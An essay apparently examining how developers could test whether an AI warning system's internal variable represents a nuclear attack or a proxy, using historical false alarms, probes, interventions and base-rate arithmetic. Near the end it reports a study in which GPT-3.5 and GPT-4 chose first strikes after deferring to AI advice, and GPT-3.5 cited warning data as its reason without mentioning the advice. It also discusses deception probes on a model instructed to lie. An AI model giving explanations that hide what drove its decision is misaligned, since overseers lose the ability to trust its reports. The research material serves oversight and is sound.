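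The mathematics behind the hypothesis suggests a more basic reason for doubt. Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealized world in which each kind of data captures everything about an event, and networks learn which observations occur close together. The similarity a network assigns to two observations a and b is then, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the chance that they occur close together. The result is 0 if they coincide only as often as chance would predict, and positive if they coincide more often.

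Suppose that missiles coincide with every item in the data, including missiles and a certain radar echo, exactly as often as that echo does. The similarity between missiles and any item then equals the similarity between the echo and that item, so the network has to give missiles and the echo the same activations. Huh and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. Any number of such networks could agree perfectly without distinguishing the event from its proxy.

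*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that networks trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data show one world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world. Radar and newspapers meet this condition poorly, because a newspaper can describe a leader's threat that no radar detects and can report a launch later than radar detects it.

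Landau and Keren object on philosophical grounds that similarity between networks can't determine which of several correlated things a state stands for. They think the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. That seems right, but comparing similar systems can still help developers check a label. If a label for missiles worked in one system but not in a similar one, they would have reason to doubt it. A label that worked in both could still be wrong, because the systems might have learned the same proxy from the same data.

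### When cars and trucks merge

Even if the machine's concept matches the human one, both can fail when conditions change. *The Moonrise Problem* gives the example of new vehicles that fill the whole range between cars and trucks. The words "car" and "truck" stay useful for the old vehicles, and by the correspondence principle any good new model should still distinguish between those cars and trucks.

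Suppose a model sorts vehicles by length into two equally common clusters, cars and trucks. Cars average 4 meters and trucks 12, and the lengths in each cluster follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 meter. A new vehicle 9 meters long is three standard deviations shorter than the average truck and five longer than the average car. The model gives a 99.97% probability that it is a truck, because it compares only these two clusters. A system might notice the poor fit by measuring the vehicle's distance from the nearest cluster, but the high probability is not evidence that the label fits.

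A check for unusual inputs would do better. Under the same model, a length of 9 meters is about 1% as likely as a truck's average length. But one odd vehicle could be a shortened truck or a measuring error. To find out whether the categories have failed, the system has to compare the two-cluster model with an alternative, such as one in which every length from 4 to 12 meters is equally likely. If new vehicles are spread evenly over that range, each one multiplies the odds in favor of the alternative by about 9 on average, and five would typically multiply them by tens of thousands.

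The post's claim that such a breakdown can in principle be detected is therefore correct for vehicles. The author assumes a warning system would also report an error and bring in a human. But a factory makes many vehicles, while a warning system might face a single attack of a new kind and have only minutes to judge it.

A system that predicts well in new conditions, as assumed here, might also predict the in-between vehicles well, in which case its prediction errors would not reveal that "car" and "truck" had stopped being useful. Developers would have to test separately whether the variable for the two categories still improved the predictions.

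### What counts as a nuclear exchange?

The label "A nuclear exchange has been initiated" also has borderline cases. The table applies three possible fixed meanings of the label to a clear attack and four harder cases.

| Situation | A nuclear weapon has exploded outside a test | A government has ordered a nuclear strike on another country | Two countries have fired nuclear weapons at each other |
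| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-out attack with the first missiles in flight | not yet | yes | not yet |
| One warning shot over the open ocean | yes | no | no |
| Accidental launch of one armed missile, still in flight | not yet | no | no |
| Nuclear device of unknown origin explodes in a port | yes | unknown | no |
| Non-nuclear attack that only disables nuclear command systems | no | no | no |

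Only the middle meaning gives a warning during the all-out attack, but it gives none during the accidental launch. People in the path of that missile need a warning whether or not anyone meant to fire it, while an officer advising on retaliation needs to know that the launch was an accident. They could all know the facts and still disagree about whether someone has "initiated" an exchange.

People disagree differently about the warning shot. One person might see it as an attempt to prevent a war, and another as the first move of a nuclear war, because the other side may answer it. The device in the port might come from a government or a terrorist group, and if a terrorist group acted alone, many people would not call the explosion an exchange between countries. The attack on the command systems involves no nuclear weapons, but it might be meant to prevent retaliation against a later nuclear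 strike. Some officials would want the alarm to sound at once, while others would worry that a nuclear alarm could provoke a nuclear war.

The answer is "no" under all three meanings on quiet nights, at moonrise and on the night of 9 November 1979, so the historical record can't show which meaning a latent matches. Proving that the latent matches "the human concept" would also require specifying whose concept, because people who agree about every past case may have different concepts.

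### Unusual inputs and concepts that no longer fit

It can be clear whether a concept applies even when the input is unusual. The moonrise at Thule was new to the radar system, but once people knew that the echo came from the moon, it was clear that there was no attack. Conversely, an attack on command systems could begin with network faults that look routine. A detector of unusual inputs would alert a human to the moonrise but not to the faults, even though only the faults raise a question about what the label covers.

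An accidental launch raises the same difficulty, because people have not agreed whether "initiated" requires a decision. The missile obeys the same physics as any other, and satellites and radars register it as usual, so a good model might predict all its data correctly. The post claims detection only where the pattern behind the label fails to carry over to new data, and here it carries over.

In 2011 Peter de Blanc wrote that when an agent replaces its model of the world, a goal stated in terms of the old model may no longer be well defined. He called this an "ontological crisis" and looked for ways to translate the old model's states into the new one's. Such a crisis can happen even if the world doesn't change. The system in *The Moonrise Problem* keeps learning while in use, so the direction that developers connected to the alarm could gradually come to represent something else. They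 could rerun old cases after every update to check for this, but none of those cases includes an attack.

Stuart Armstrong's 2020 term "model splintering" describes cases where the features behind a rule no longer fit together in a new model, so people can extend the rule in several ways. The borderline attacks are examples. Most people's idea of a nuclear war combines orders, launches, explosions and retaliation, but the warning shot involves an explosion without retaliation, and the accident involves a launch without an order to attack.

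A commenter on the post proposed that a system should have variables that track the relationships between its latents, since those relationships can change when the system's model changes. A warning system could then detect some of these cases by tracking orders, launches, explosions and retaliation separately, and alerting a human whenever some were present without the others. This would work for the warning shot, the accident and the device in the port if each variable was reliable. The system would still miss the attack on the command systems, which includes none of the four, unless the developers had thought to add a variable for it.

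## What tests would tell the event from a proxy?

To tell which of two things a latent represents, developers need a case in which each would give the latent a different value. The four main candidates are the event itself, a missile-like sensor signal, the operators' belief that an attack is under way, and talk about nuclear war. In past false alarms, some of these were present and others absent, so developers could feed records of those incidents to the system and read the latent.

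### Four false alarms

In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's displays without passing through any sensor. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack, so the military canceled the alert. It is still unclear how the simulation got onto the displays. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

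The faulty chip of June 1980 was in the equipment that sent NORAD's assessments to other command posts, so it did not affect the sensors either. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that on 3 June a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. According to the two senators, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

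A timeline the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) assembled from declassified documents makes the officers look less certain. Three minutes after the first display, NORAD reported no detections, yet 21 minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of more senior people. Hart and Goldwater explain the conference as a way of closing the incident, but the project considers that explanation too generous. Some officers may have been following a checklist regardless of what they believed, so developers can't simply infer an operator's belief from what he did.

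On 26 September 1983, Soviet software misread a satellite's signal in difficult lighting and reported one missile launch from the United States, then several more. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains why the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch, the system was new, and he did not expect the United States to launch a surprise attack with a handful of missiles. Physics Today adds that ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. The Arms Control Association repeats Petrov's later statement that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. But Podvig thinks the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and that higher command centers would probably have recognized it as false anyway.

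On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a real rocket, but it was on a scientific flight from Norway. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reports that the rocket's radar signature closely resembled a Trident II, an American submarine missile, and that President Yeltsin soon had a nuclear briefcase in front of him. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin only saw a demonstration the day after the launch. Norway had announced the flight, but the announcement apparently never reached the radar's operators.

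### What each meaning predicts

The table adds three cases that developers could create themselves. "High" and "low" are the values a latent with that meaning should have.

| Test case | The event itself | Missile-like sensor signal | Operators' belief | Talk about nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated attack on NORAD's displays, 1979 | low | low | high for some officials | low |
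| Faulty chip, 1980 | low | low | low after the first minutes | low |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | low | high | low | no change |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | low | high | unclear | low |
| A new novel about nuclear war | low | low | low | high |
| A false news report that missiles are on their way | low | low | low, if the operators check their sensors | high |
| A simulated launch that nobody has noticed yet | high | low | low | low |

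In the last case, the simulated records must contain some trace of the launch. Otherwise, even a latent that represents the event itself would stay low. For example, underwater microphones might record missiles leaving a submarine while a fault keeps the satellites from reporting the launch and the missiles are still below the radars' horizon.

The first column also assumes that the system has had time to weigh all its records. In the first minutes of the 1983 alarm, the radars would have shown nothing even during a real attack, so a latent for the event could reasonably have risen. It should have fallen once the missiles were due to appear on radar and did not, while a latent for the satellite signal would have stayed high. Developers should therefore read the latent minute by minute. They should also compare it with its value before the alarm, since the autumn of 1983 was tense and talk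 of war may already have raised it.

Getting the records is harder. Podvig says that documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, so developers would probably have to reconstruct the sensor data for 1983 and 1995 and might leave out something important. A system that has read about Petrov might also recognize the 1983 incident and give a low value for that reason.

Less famous cases would reduce this second risk. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander ran his combat computer in training mode while showing the site to a party official. The General Staff received a report of an apparent attack from China, and the alarm lasted until about seven minutes before the predicted impact. On 3 October 1979, an American radar picked up a spent rocket about to fall out of orbit and reported both a launch and an impact. The moon's echoes at Thule had produced no predicted impacts, so this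 case would catch a latent that gets moonrises right only because it depends on a predicted impact. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four real submarine missiles in an exercise, and one briefly looked like a possible threat.

### A Bayesian comparison

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each reading on the odds between two meanings:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | meaning 1) / P(reading | meaning 2).

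Suppose developers initially consider the four meanings equally likely, and that a latent takes the value its meaning predicts 90% of the time, with independent errors. The exception is the operators' belief in 1995, where the prediction is unclear, so high and low each have a probability of 50%. In 1979, "operators" includes the officials who believed the warning. Now suppose the latent is low in the first six cases and high in the simulated launch.

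| Case and reading | Odds (event : signal : belief : talk) | Probability that the latent stands for the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any test | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 25% |
| 1979, low | 9 : 9 : 1 : 9 | 32% |
| 1980, low | 9 : 9 : 1 : 9 | 32% |
| 1983, low | 9 : 1 : 1 : 9 | 45% |
| 1995, low | 81 : 1 : 5 : 81 | 48% |
| War novel, low | 81 : 1 : 5 : 9 | 84% |
| False news report, low | 81 : 1 : 5 : 1 | 92% |
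| Unnoticed simulated launch, high | 729 : 1 : 5 : 1 | 99% |

The low value for the war novel has a probability of 0.9 under "event" and 0.1 under "talk", so it multiplies the odds of "event" over "talk" by nine. The 1980 case leaves the odds unchanged because all four meanings predict the same value, and a hundred quiet nights would not change them either. The 1980 case does count against a fifth meaning, "the number on the display", under which the value would have been high.

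If the latent were low in the simulated launch, the probability would drop from 92% to 56%.

The 92% also depends on which meanings are on the list. Suppose developers add the possibility that the latent goes high only when the operators are convinced and a second warning system agrees with them. Such a latent would be low in the first six cases, exactly as one that represents the event would be. If all the meanings start with equal odds, "event" and the new meaning each have a probability of 81/169, or 48%, after six cases. A broken latent that never goes high would pass all six cases too. Only the simulated launch counts against the new meaning or the broken latent.

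Even that case would not count against a latent that detects simulations, but the 1979 case might if the new simulator leaves traces similar to those of NORAD's old software.

### Labels that disagree, and a probe that stays the same

The tests in the table apply to a latent that developers have already chosen. If they find it by fitting a probe, they can also add to the fitting data cases where the labels disagree, which was Jayabahu's remedy for perfect aliasing. Jayabahu notes that this rules out the rival label but doesn't single out one direction in the activations. The probe could still be detecting a third property that fits the new data equally well.

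Developers can work out in advance how many examples will separate two labels. Suppose researchers label a model's answers by whether they told it to lie, but want a probe for whether it lied. If half of the instructions are honest and half deceptive, the labels agree on a share

½ × [(1 − h) + d]

of the examples, where h and d are the rates at which the model lies under honest and deceptive instructions. With h = 0 and d = 0.65, they agree on 82.5%. Only the other 17.5% can show which label a probe follows.

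For an alarm, there are many cases of a sensor signal without an attack. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 that evaluated a possible threat to North America. If developers used the records behind them as negative examples, a probe could no longer succeed by detecting that a sensor has picked up something threatening. It could still succeed by detecting that two kinds of sensor have done so, because there are no examples of the opposite case, a real attack without a signal.

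Developers should fit a probe once and apply it unchanged to every test case. If they refit it each time, they can't tell whether a different score comes from the system or from the new weights. Jayabahu compared pairs of prompts under which a model lied about equally often. Within a pair, the AUROC of refitted probes differed by a median of 0.335, while that of the unchanged probe differed by 0.025. Natarajan and colleagues, whom Jayabahu cites, fitted about 2,000 deception probes, scored them on the same data, and attributed 70.6% of the variation in AUROC to the instructions used in fitting.

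Keeping the probe unchanged makes the results comparable, but a probe that detects the operators' belief would also give consistent results on every night when that belief is correct.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may also do well by learning the task itself, even if the system has no variable for the property. Yoo and Skapars credit this warning to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for it. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network would not be expected to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

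Developers of an alarm could give each radar station a random label and train probes to predict it from the activations. Suppose a large probe is 97% accurate on attacks in simulated data and 95% accurate on the random labels, while a small probe is 94% and 55% accurate. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, is 2 percentage points for the large probe and 39 for the small one. The small probe is therefore better evidence that the system already separated the simulated attacks from ordinary nights.

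Developers could run a broader control by repeating their whole search for a "nuclear exchange" latent on an untrained copy of the system. If they found an equally convincing latent there, the one in the trained system would mean very little. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce equally plausible results on neural networks with random weights. The title refers to neuroscientists who showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found, using standard methods, that some regions of its brain seemed to predict social emotions. The paper also recommends testing an explanation against explicit alternatives, which is the purpose of the table of predictions.

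Neither control can distinguish the event from a proxy that the system has learned to represent. For example, a probe for the operators' belief would have high selectivity and fail on the untrained copy, just as a probe for the event should.

### Removing or faking one sensor at a time

Hart and Goldwater call combining infrared satellites and radars an important cross-check because the two detect different physical effects. Developers can use the same idea to find out what raises a latent variable's value.

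Researchers could simulate an attack and delete the satellite data. A latent for the satellite signal should drop to its baseline, while a latent for the event should stay high because the radars still show missiles. Next, they could restore the satellite data but change the displays to show no attack and rewrite the officers' messages to match. A latent for the operators' belief should then drop. To test whether a latent represents talk about the attack, they could remove all mention of it from newspapers and broadcasts.

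Developers can also add a false launch to one sensor's data on an ordinary night and measure how far the latent rises. Even a latent that represents an attack may rise for a while, as in the first minutes of the 1983 alarm. If developers fake every source consistently, such a latent should rise and stay high, because nothing in the data shows that there is no attack. A high value counts against the latent representing an attack only when the unaltered records are enough to reveal the fake.

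Hart and Goldwater ask whether the officers of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack if erroneous data had come first. Developers could test the system for the same problem by reproducing the chip fault and then, ten minutes later, simulating a launch. If they had trained it with the June alarms as negative examples, it might have learned that erratic numbers on a display mean there is no attack, and the latent might stay low when it should rise.

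Tests that edit a night's records are the most useful for an alarm because they show which records the latent depends on. But the edited records may conflict with others that nobody thought to change, and the system might then treat the night as a data error. A real attack with one sensor out of service would not contain that conflict.

### Changing the latent itself

Developers can also change the latent without changing the records. Geiger and colleagues describe interchange interventions, in which researchers run a network on one input but set one of its variables to the value it would have on another. For the alarm, developers could take the latent's value from a simulated attack, insert it while the system processes records from a quiet night, and see what the system predicts for the next hour.

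If the latent stands for the event, the system should predict explosions in the seismic records. If it stands for the operators' belief, the system should predict alert messages and aircraft taking off, but no explosions. A latent for the sensor signal should mainly change the predicted radar or satellite data, and one for talk of an attack should change the predicted headlines. The predicted explosions are the best evidence, because alerts and headlines would also follow a real attack.

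Intervening on the latent shows how the system uses it, but not what in the world raises it. If the moon raised the latent, as it set off the alarm at Thule, and the system then predicted explosions, the intervention would give the result developers hoped for even though the alarm would still sound at every moonrise.

A latent that is easy to read may also have little effect on the model's behaviour. Jayabahu tested two probes in a game where a Gemma model was instructed to lie to rivals. The probe fitted on both allies and rivals predicted the secret bit much better than the probe fitted only on allies. Jayabahu then added each probe's direction to the model's activations in varying amounts. When the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 36.5% to 52.4% with the more accurate probe's direction, and from 16.1% to 92.9% with the other. Developers who choose a latent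 for its effects may therefore pick a different one from those who choose it for its accuracy. Jayabahu also warns that adding the same amount on every trial may just push the model towards one answer, which doesn't show that the model uses the truth.

Causal tests can also support several explanations at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exactly one of A and B is true". A program can compute this function by checking that A or B is true and that they are not both true, or by checking for either "A without B" or "B without A". The intermediate steps of these two methods mean different things.

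Méloux and colleagues used interventions to test two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network. Each algorithm also matched several different groups of neurons. Starting instead from the network, they looked for parts that could do the whole task alone and found many, each with several consistent interpretations.

The result shows that a perfect score on interventions doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique, even when researchers can try every input. These networks are tiny, so it doesn't show how many explanations a large system would allow. For the alarm, an explanation with a "missile attack" step and one with an "operators are convinced" step might both pass on every night in the test data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network. That is reasonable for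 many purposes, but the two explanations of the alarm lead to different predictions about an attack that nobody notices.

### Agreement between systems, and checks for natural latents

Separately trained systems may agree because they learned the same proxy, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they represent the event. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a more precise way to compare them. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and its algorithm estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without requiring anyone to specify it. The algorithm is therefore useful when nobody knows the right label, but a positive result doesn't identify the interpretation they share.

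Developers could learn more by giving the systems different data. A system that has never received newspapers, broadcasts or messages has little opportunity to learn a variable for talk about war. If its latent rises and falls with the first system's latent across many cases, including war scares and false news reports, the two latents are unlikely to represent talk about war. They could still represent a sensor signal that both systems receive.

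Developers can test both conditions for natural latents, mediation and redundancy. To test mediation, they would take nights with the same latent value and check whether one sensor's reports still help predict another's. Suppose the latent is low on 1,000 nights, and on those nights the satellites report a possible launch 100 times and the radars 50 times. If the latent explains everything the sensors have in common, both should report a possible launch on about five of those nights (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05). If both do so on 20 nights, something else connects them, perhaps ordinary missile tests. To test redundancy, developers would train one model to predict the latent from radar data alone and another to predict it from satellite data alone, then check whether both succeed.

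A failed mediation check reveals a common cause that the latent leaves out, even one nobody had thought of. A pass is much less informative, because proxies can pass too. Researchers are still working out how to apply such checks inside a large language model.

### Proxies nobody has thought of

Routine operation can expose proxies that a test designer would not have thought of. Besides the 147 conferences about possible threats, Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine ones in the same 18 months. Each was caused by something physical that the sensors had picked up or by a change to the sensors. If the latent went high in one of these cases, developers could look for the cause, much as the engineers at Thule did after each false alarm. If it stayed low in all of them, its false alarm rate in such cases would be at most about 3/3,703, or 0.08%, with 95% confidence, provided the cases are independent.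 That figure would not measure how often the latent misses attacks.

Describing activations in words can also suggest a proxy to test. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction using the eight examples with the highest values along it and the eight with the lowest.

If a developer ran this method on an alarm latent, it might return "scripts for military exercises" instead of the "nuclear attack" she expected, and she would then know what to test next. But a description can reflect only the examples it is based on. If the latent's highest values all come from simulated attacks, "a nuclear attack begins" would fit them whether the latent stands for the event, the signal or the operators' belief. Yoo and Skapars call their descriptions descriptive rather than causal, and did not test them by changing the activations.

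Varying the simulations at random is another way to find proxies without having to name them first. If every simulated attack begins at night, the latent may partly represent darkness. Choosing the hour, season, weapon and target at random breaks such accidental links, including ones nobody noticed, but only for features the simulator can vary.

These methods can't expose a proxy that is present in every simulated attack and absent from every peaceful record. Such a proxy could arise from expectations like Petrov's. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and Podvig writes that the Soviet side expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. Both expectations were sensible and helped officers dismiss false alarms. But if the people who write the simulations share them, every simulated attack will be large and follow a crisis. A latent for "a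 large attack after a crisis" would be high in all simulated attacks and low in all historical false alarms, but it would also stay low for a single missile launched by accident on a quiet day.

Developers who know about this proxy can simulate the accidental launch and see whether the latent responds, but they can't design such a test for a condition they all take for granted without realizing it.

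## How far can an alarm of uncertain meaning be relied on?

All these tests will still leave some doubt about what the latent represents, so people would have to decide how to respond to a warning that might be about something else. Even if the latent is labeled correctly, most warnings would probably be false, because nuclear attacks are so rare.

### How often a warning would be real

Suppose the system checks its latent once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and that one check in a million gives a false alarm. That makes about 0.53 false alarms a year. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 1% a year and that the alarm never misses one. The share of alarms that are real is then

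0.01 / (0.01 + 0.53) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack. If it were 0.1% a year, about 0.2% of alarms would be real, and if it were 10%, about 16% would be.

An alarm that is real 2% of the time is still informative. On these assumptions, it raises the chance that an attack has just begun from about one in 53 million, the figure for an ordinary minute, to one in 54.

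For half of the alarms to be real, there could be only one false alarm a century. Engineers would need about 300 years without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, by the same rule that limits what clean drills can show.

The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack on a particular day is 1% and the expected number of false alarms that day is 0.00144, an alarm has about an 87% chance of being real. But a crisis also brings exercises, aircraft movements and talk of war, which could set off a latent that represents a proxy. If false alarms were ten times as common, the chance would drop to 41%.

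### A second channel

Developers could require two systems to agree before the alarm sounds. Suppose each system checks once a minute and gives a false alarm in one check in a million. If their errors are independent, both will give one in the same minute once in a trillion checks, or about once in two million years. Nearly every joint alarm would then be real.

The calculation changes if the two systems share even a few causes of error. In the table, both systems still detect every attack.

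| Share of one system's false alarms that also set off the other | Joint false alarms per year | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only by coincidence | 0.0000005 | 99.99% |
| 1% | 0.005 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.26 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.53 | 2% |

Two systems trained on the same data could easily fail for the same reasons. If both learned a latent for "a large attack after a crisis", both might give a false alarm during a big exercise at a tense moment and miss an accidental launch.

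Shared errors also weaken the opposite arrangement, in which either system can sound the alarm. Two systems that each miss half of all attacks will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent, but still half if they miss the same attacks.

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, recommends running such systems in parallel, without letting one read another's output, and training them on different data. This would remove some shared errors, but the systems could still rely on the same proxy if it occurs in both sets of data. The AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested made correlated errors even though they were developed separately. Physically different sensors, such as a radar and an infrared satellite, are more likely to make independent errors.

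Developers could estimate how often both systems raise false alarms together by lowering their thresholds until false alarms became common, then counting how many coincided. They would have to assume that strong false signals coincide about as often as weak ones.

### If the latent might stand for a proxy

The calculations so far assume that the label is right, at least for one system. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the latent represents a proxy that misses half of real attacks and gives ten times as many false alarms. The expected number of real alarms a year is

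0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.009,

and the expected number of false ones is

0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 5.3 ≈ 1.5.

The chance that an alarm is real falls from about 2% to about 0.6%. An alarm in a given minute also raises the chance that the latent represents the proxy from 20% to 71%, because the proxy sets off the alarm much more often.

However, a proxy this noisy would soon become apparent. The chance of no alarms in a peaceful year would be about 59% if the latent represented the event, but only about 0.5% if it represented the proxy. One peaceful year without an alarm would therefore reduce the chance that the latent represents the proxy from 20% to about 0.2%.

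A proxy is more dangerous if it gives no more false alarms than a latent for the event would, because peaceful years then provide no evidence against it. If such a proxy misses half of all attacks, about 1.7% of alarms would be real, almost the same as with the right label, so doubt about the label hardly changes the chance that an alarm is real.

It has a much larger effect on what silence means. Suppose other evidence has convinced officers that there is a 50% chance that an attack has begun, and the alarm is silent. If it never missed an attack, they could relax. With a 20% chance of the quiet proxy, the alarm would miss one attack in ten on average, and the chance of an attack would still be

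(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

### Looking, ranking and acting

How much the uncertain meaning matters depends on how people use the latent. The least demanding use is to prompt an officer to check the sensors. One or two false prompts a year would be a small burden for a warning center, since NORAD held 147 conferences about possible threats in 18 months around 1980. Even a warning with a 0.6% chance of being real would justify ten minutes of checking. The main risk is that officers start to treat the absence of a prompt as an all-clear.

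Analysts could also use the latent to decide which records to read first. This needs no cutoff, so there are no false alarms in the usual sense, but evidence of an attack that the latent misses could be read last. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes related software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the U.S. Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. The paper also describes proposals to compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or to look for odd readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

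These tools could have helped in some past false alarms. But comparison with known missiles is least reliable for a new kind of missile. A filter that hides doubtful tracks is also riskier than a ranking that puts them last, because nobody can scroll down to find hidden tracks.

Agahi also points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that AI systems may lack. The system in *The Moonrise Problem* could get some of that context from newspapers, but it could also learn a latent for talk about war from them.

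The most demanding use is to trigger action. If p is the chance that a warning is real, acting on it makes sense only if

p × (harm prevented in a real attack) > (1 − p) × (harm done by a false alarm).

For p = 0.6%, the harm prevented would have to be at least 164 times the harm done. Moving a leader to a shelter might meet this condition, but launching missiles would not, because it would start a nuclear exchange if the alarm were false and would not stop the incoming warheads if it were real.

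Putting forces on alert is less drastic, but it can change the evidence. Tao describes how the other country might notice the alert, take it as a sign of hostile intent and put its own forces on alert, which would seem to confirm the original warning. A second channel that picked up this response would not be independent of the first.

Some planners want to act even earlier. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the U.S. military is adding AI to systems that predict a launch before it happens, as part of a doctrine called "left of launch", which includes disabling an enemy's weapons in advance. Such a prediction would be harder still to check, because if the military acted on it and no launch followed, nobody could tell whether the action had prevented one or the prediction had been wrong.

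### Do people check what the machine tells them?

Having a person review an alarm before anyone acts on it helps only if that person can disagree with the alarm. Tao tested 113 people for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In each of five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, participants had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI.

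After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's advice had been reliable throughout for one group, while for another it had once included an absurdly high risk estimate in a safe situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a strike.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
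| --- | --- |
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The participants were not the people who would make such a decision, and 68% reported no significant expertise. The experiment tested the effect in only one crisis, and no group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring partly to advice in general. Tao thinks the bias could be weaker in a real crisis, because people would be more careful, or stronger, because of stress and years of good experience with the system. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, offers evidence from outside the laboratory, noting that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved.

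If the result holds for officers, they would trust an alarm most after years without a visible mistake. A latent for "a large attack after a crisis" could have that record. The result for the third group suggests that letting officers see the alarm fail in training could help, though Tao measured the effect only within a single session.

Tao also gave the crises to two older language models, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice that had been reliable so far, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the warning data as its reason and did not mention the advice. So a second AI that reads the first one's output is not an independent check, and its explanation may not reveal that it relied on that output.

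### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point. The retired general Jack Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the statement is not binding. It also covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warnings that precede it.

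An earlier American promise went further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. This arguably covers warnings, since they inform such decisions, but it doesn't rule out an AI alarm, because an officer who reads the alarm and passes it on is also "in the loop". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who proposed a pledge of this kind while working at the White House, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning.

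Current American law is also favorable to AI in early warning. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* lists stronger early warning networks among the opportunities AI offers. It also sets a U.S. policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning.

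The developments of 2026 mostly concern the use of weapons too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June a Senate committee approved a draft defense bill that would prohibit AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses involving military AI, which could be useful if it included warning systems. By mid-November the full Senate had not taken up the bill, and negotiators were working on a compromise with the House, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House and Senate versions both expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not enact a final bill.

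In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel might help if one side's exercise set off a false alarm on the other side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the Chinese news agency's more general account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions early warning.

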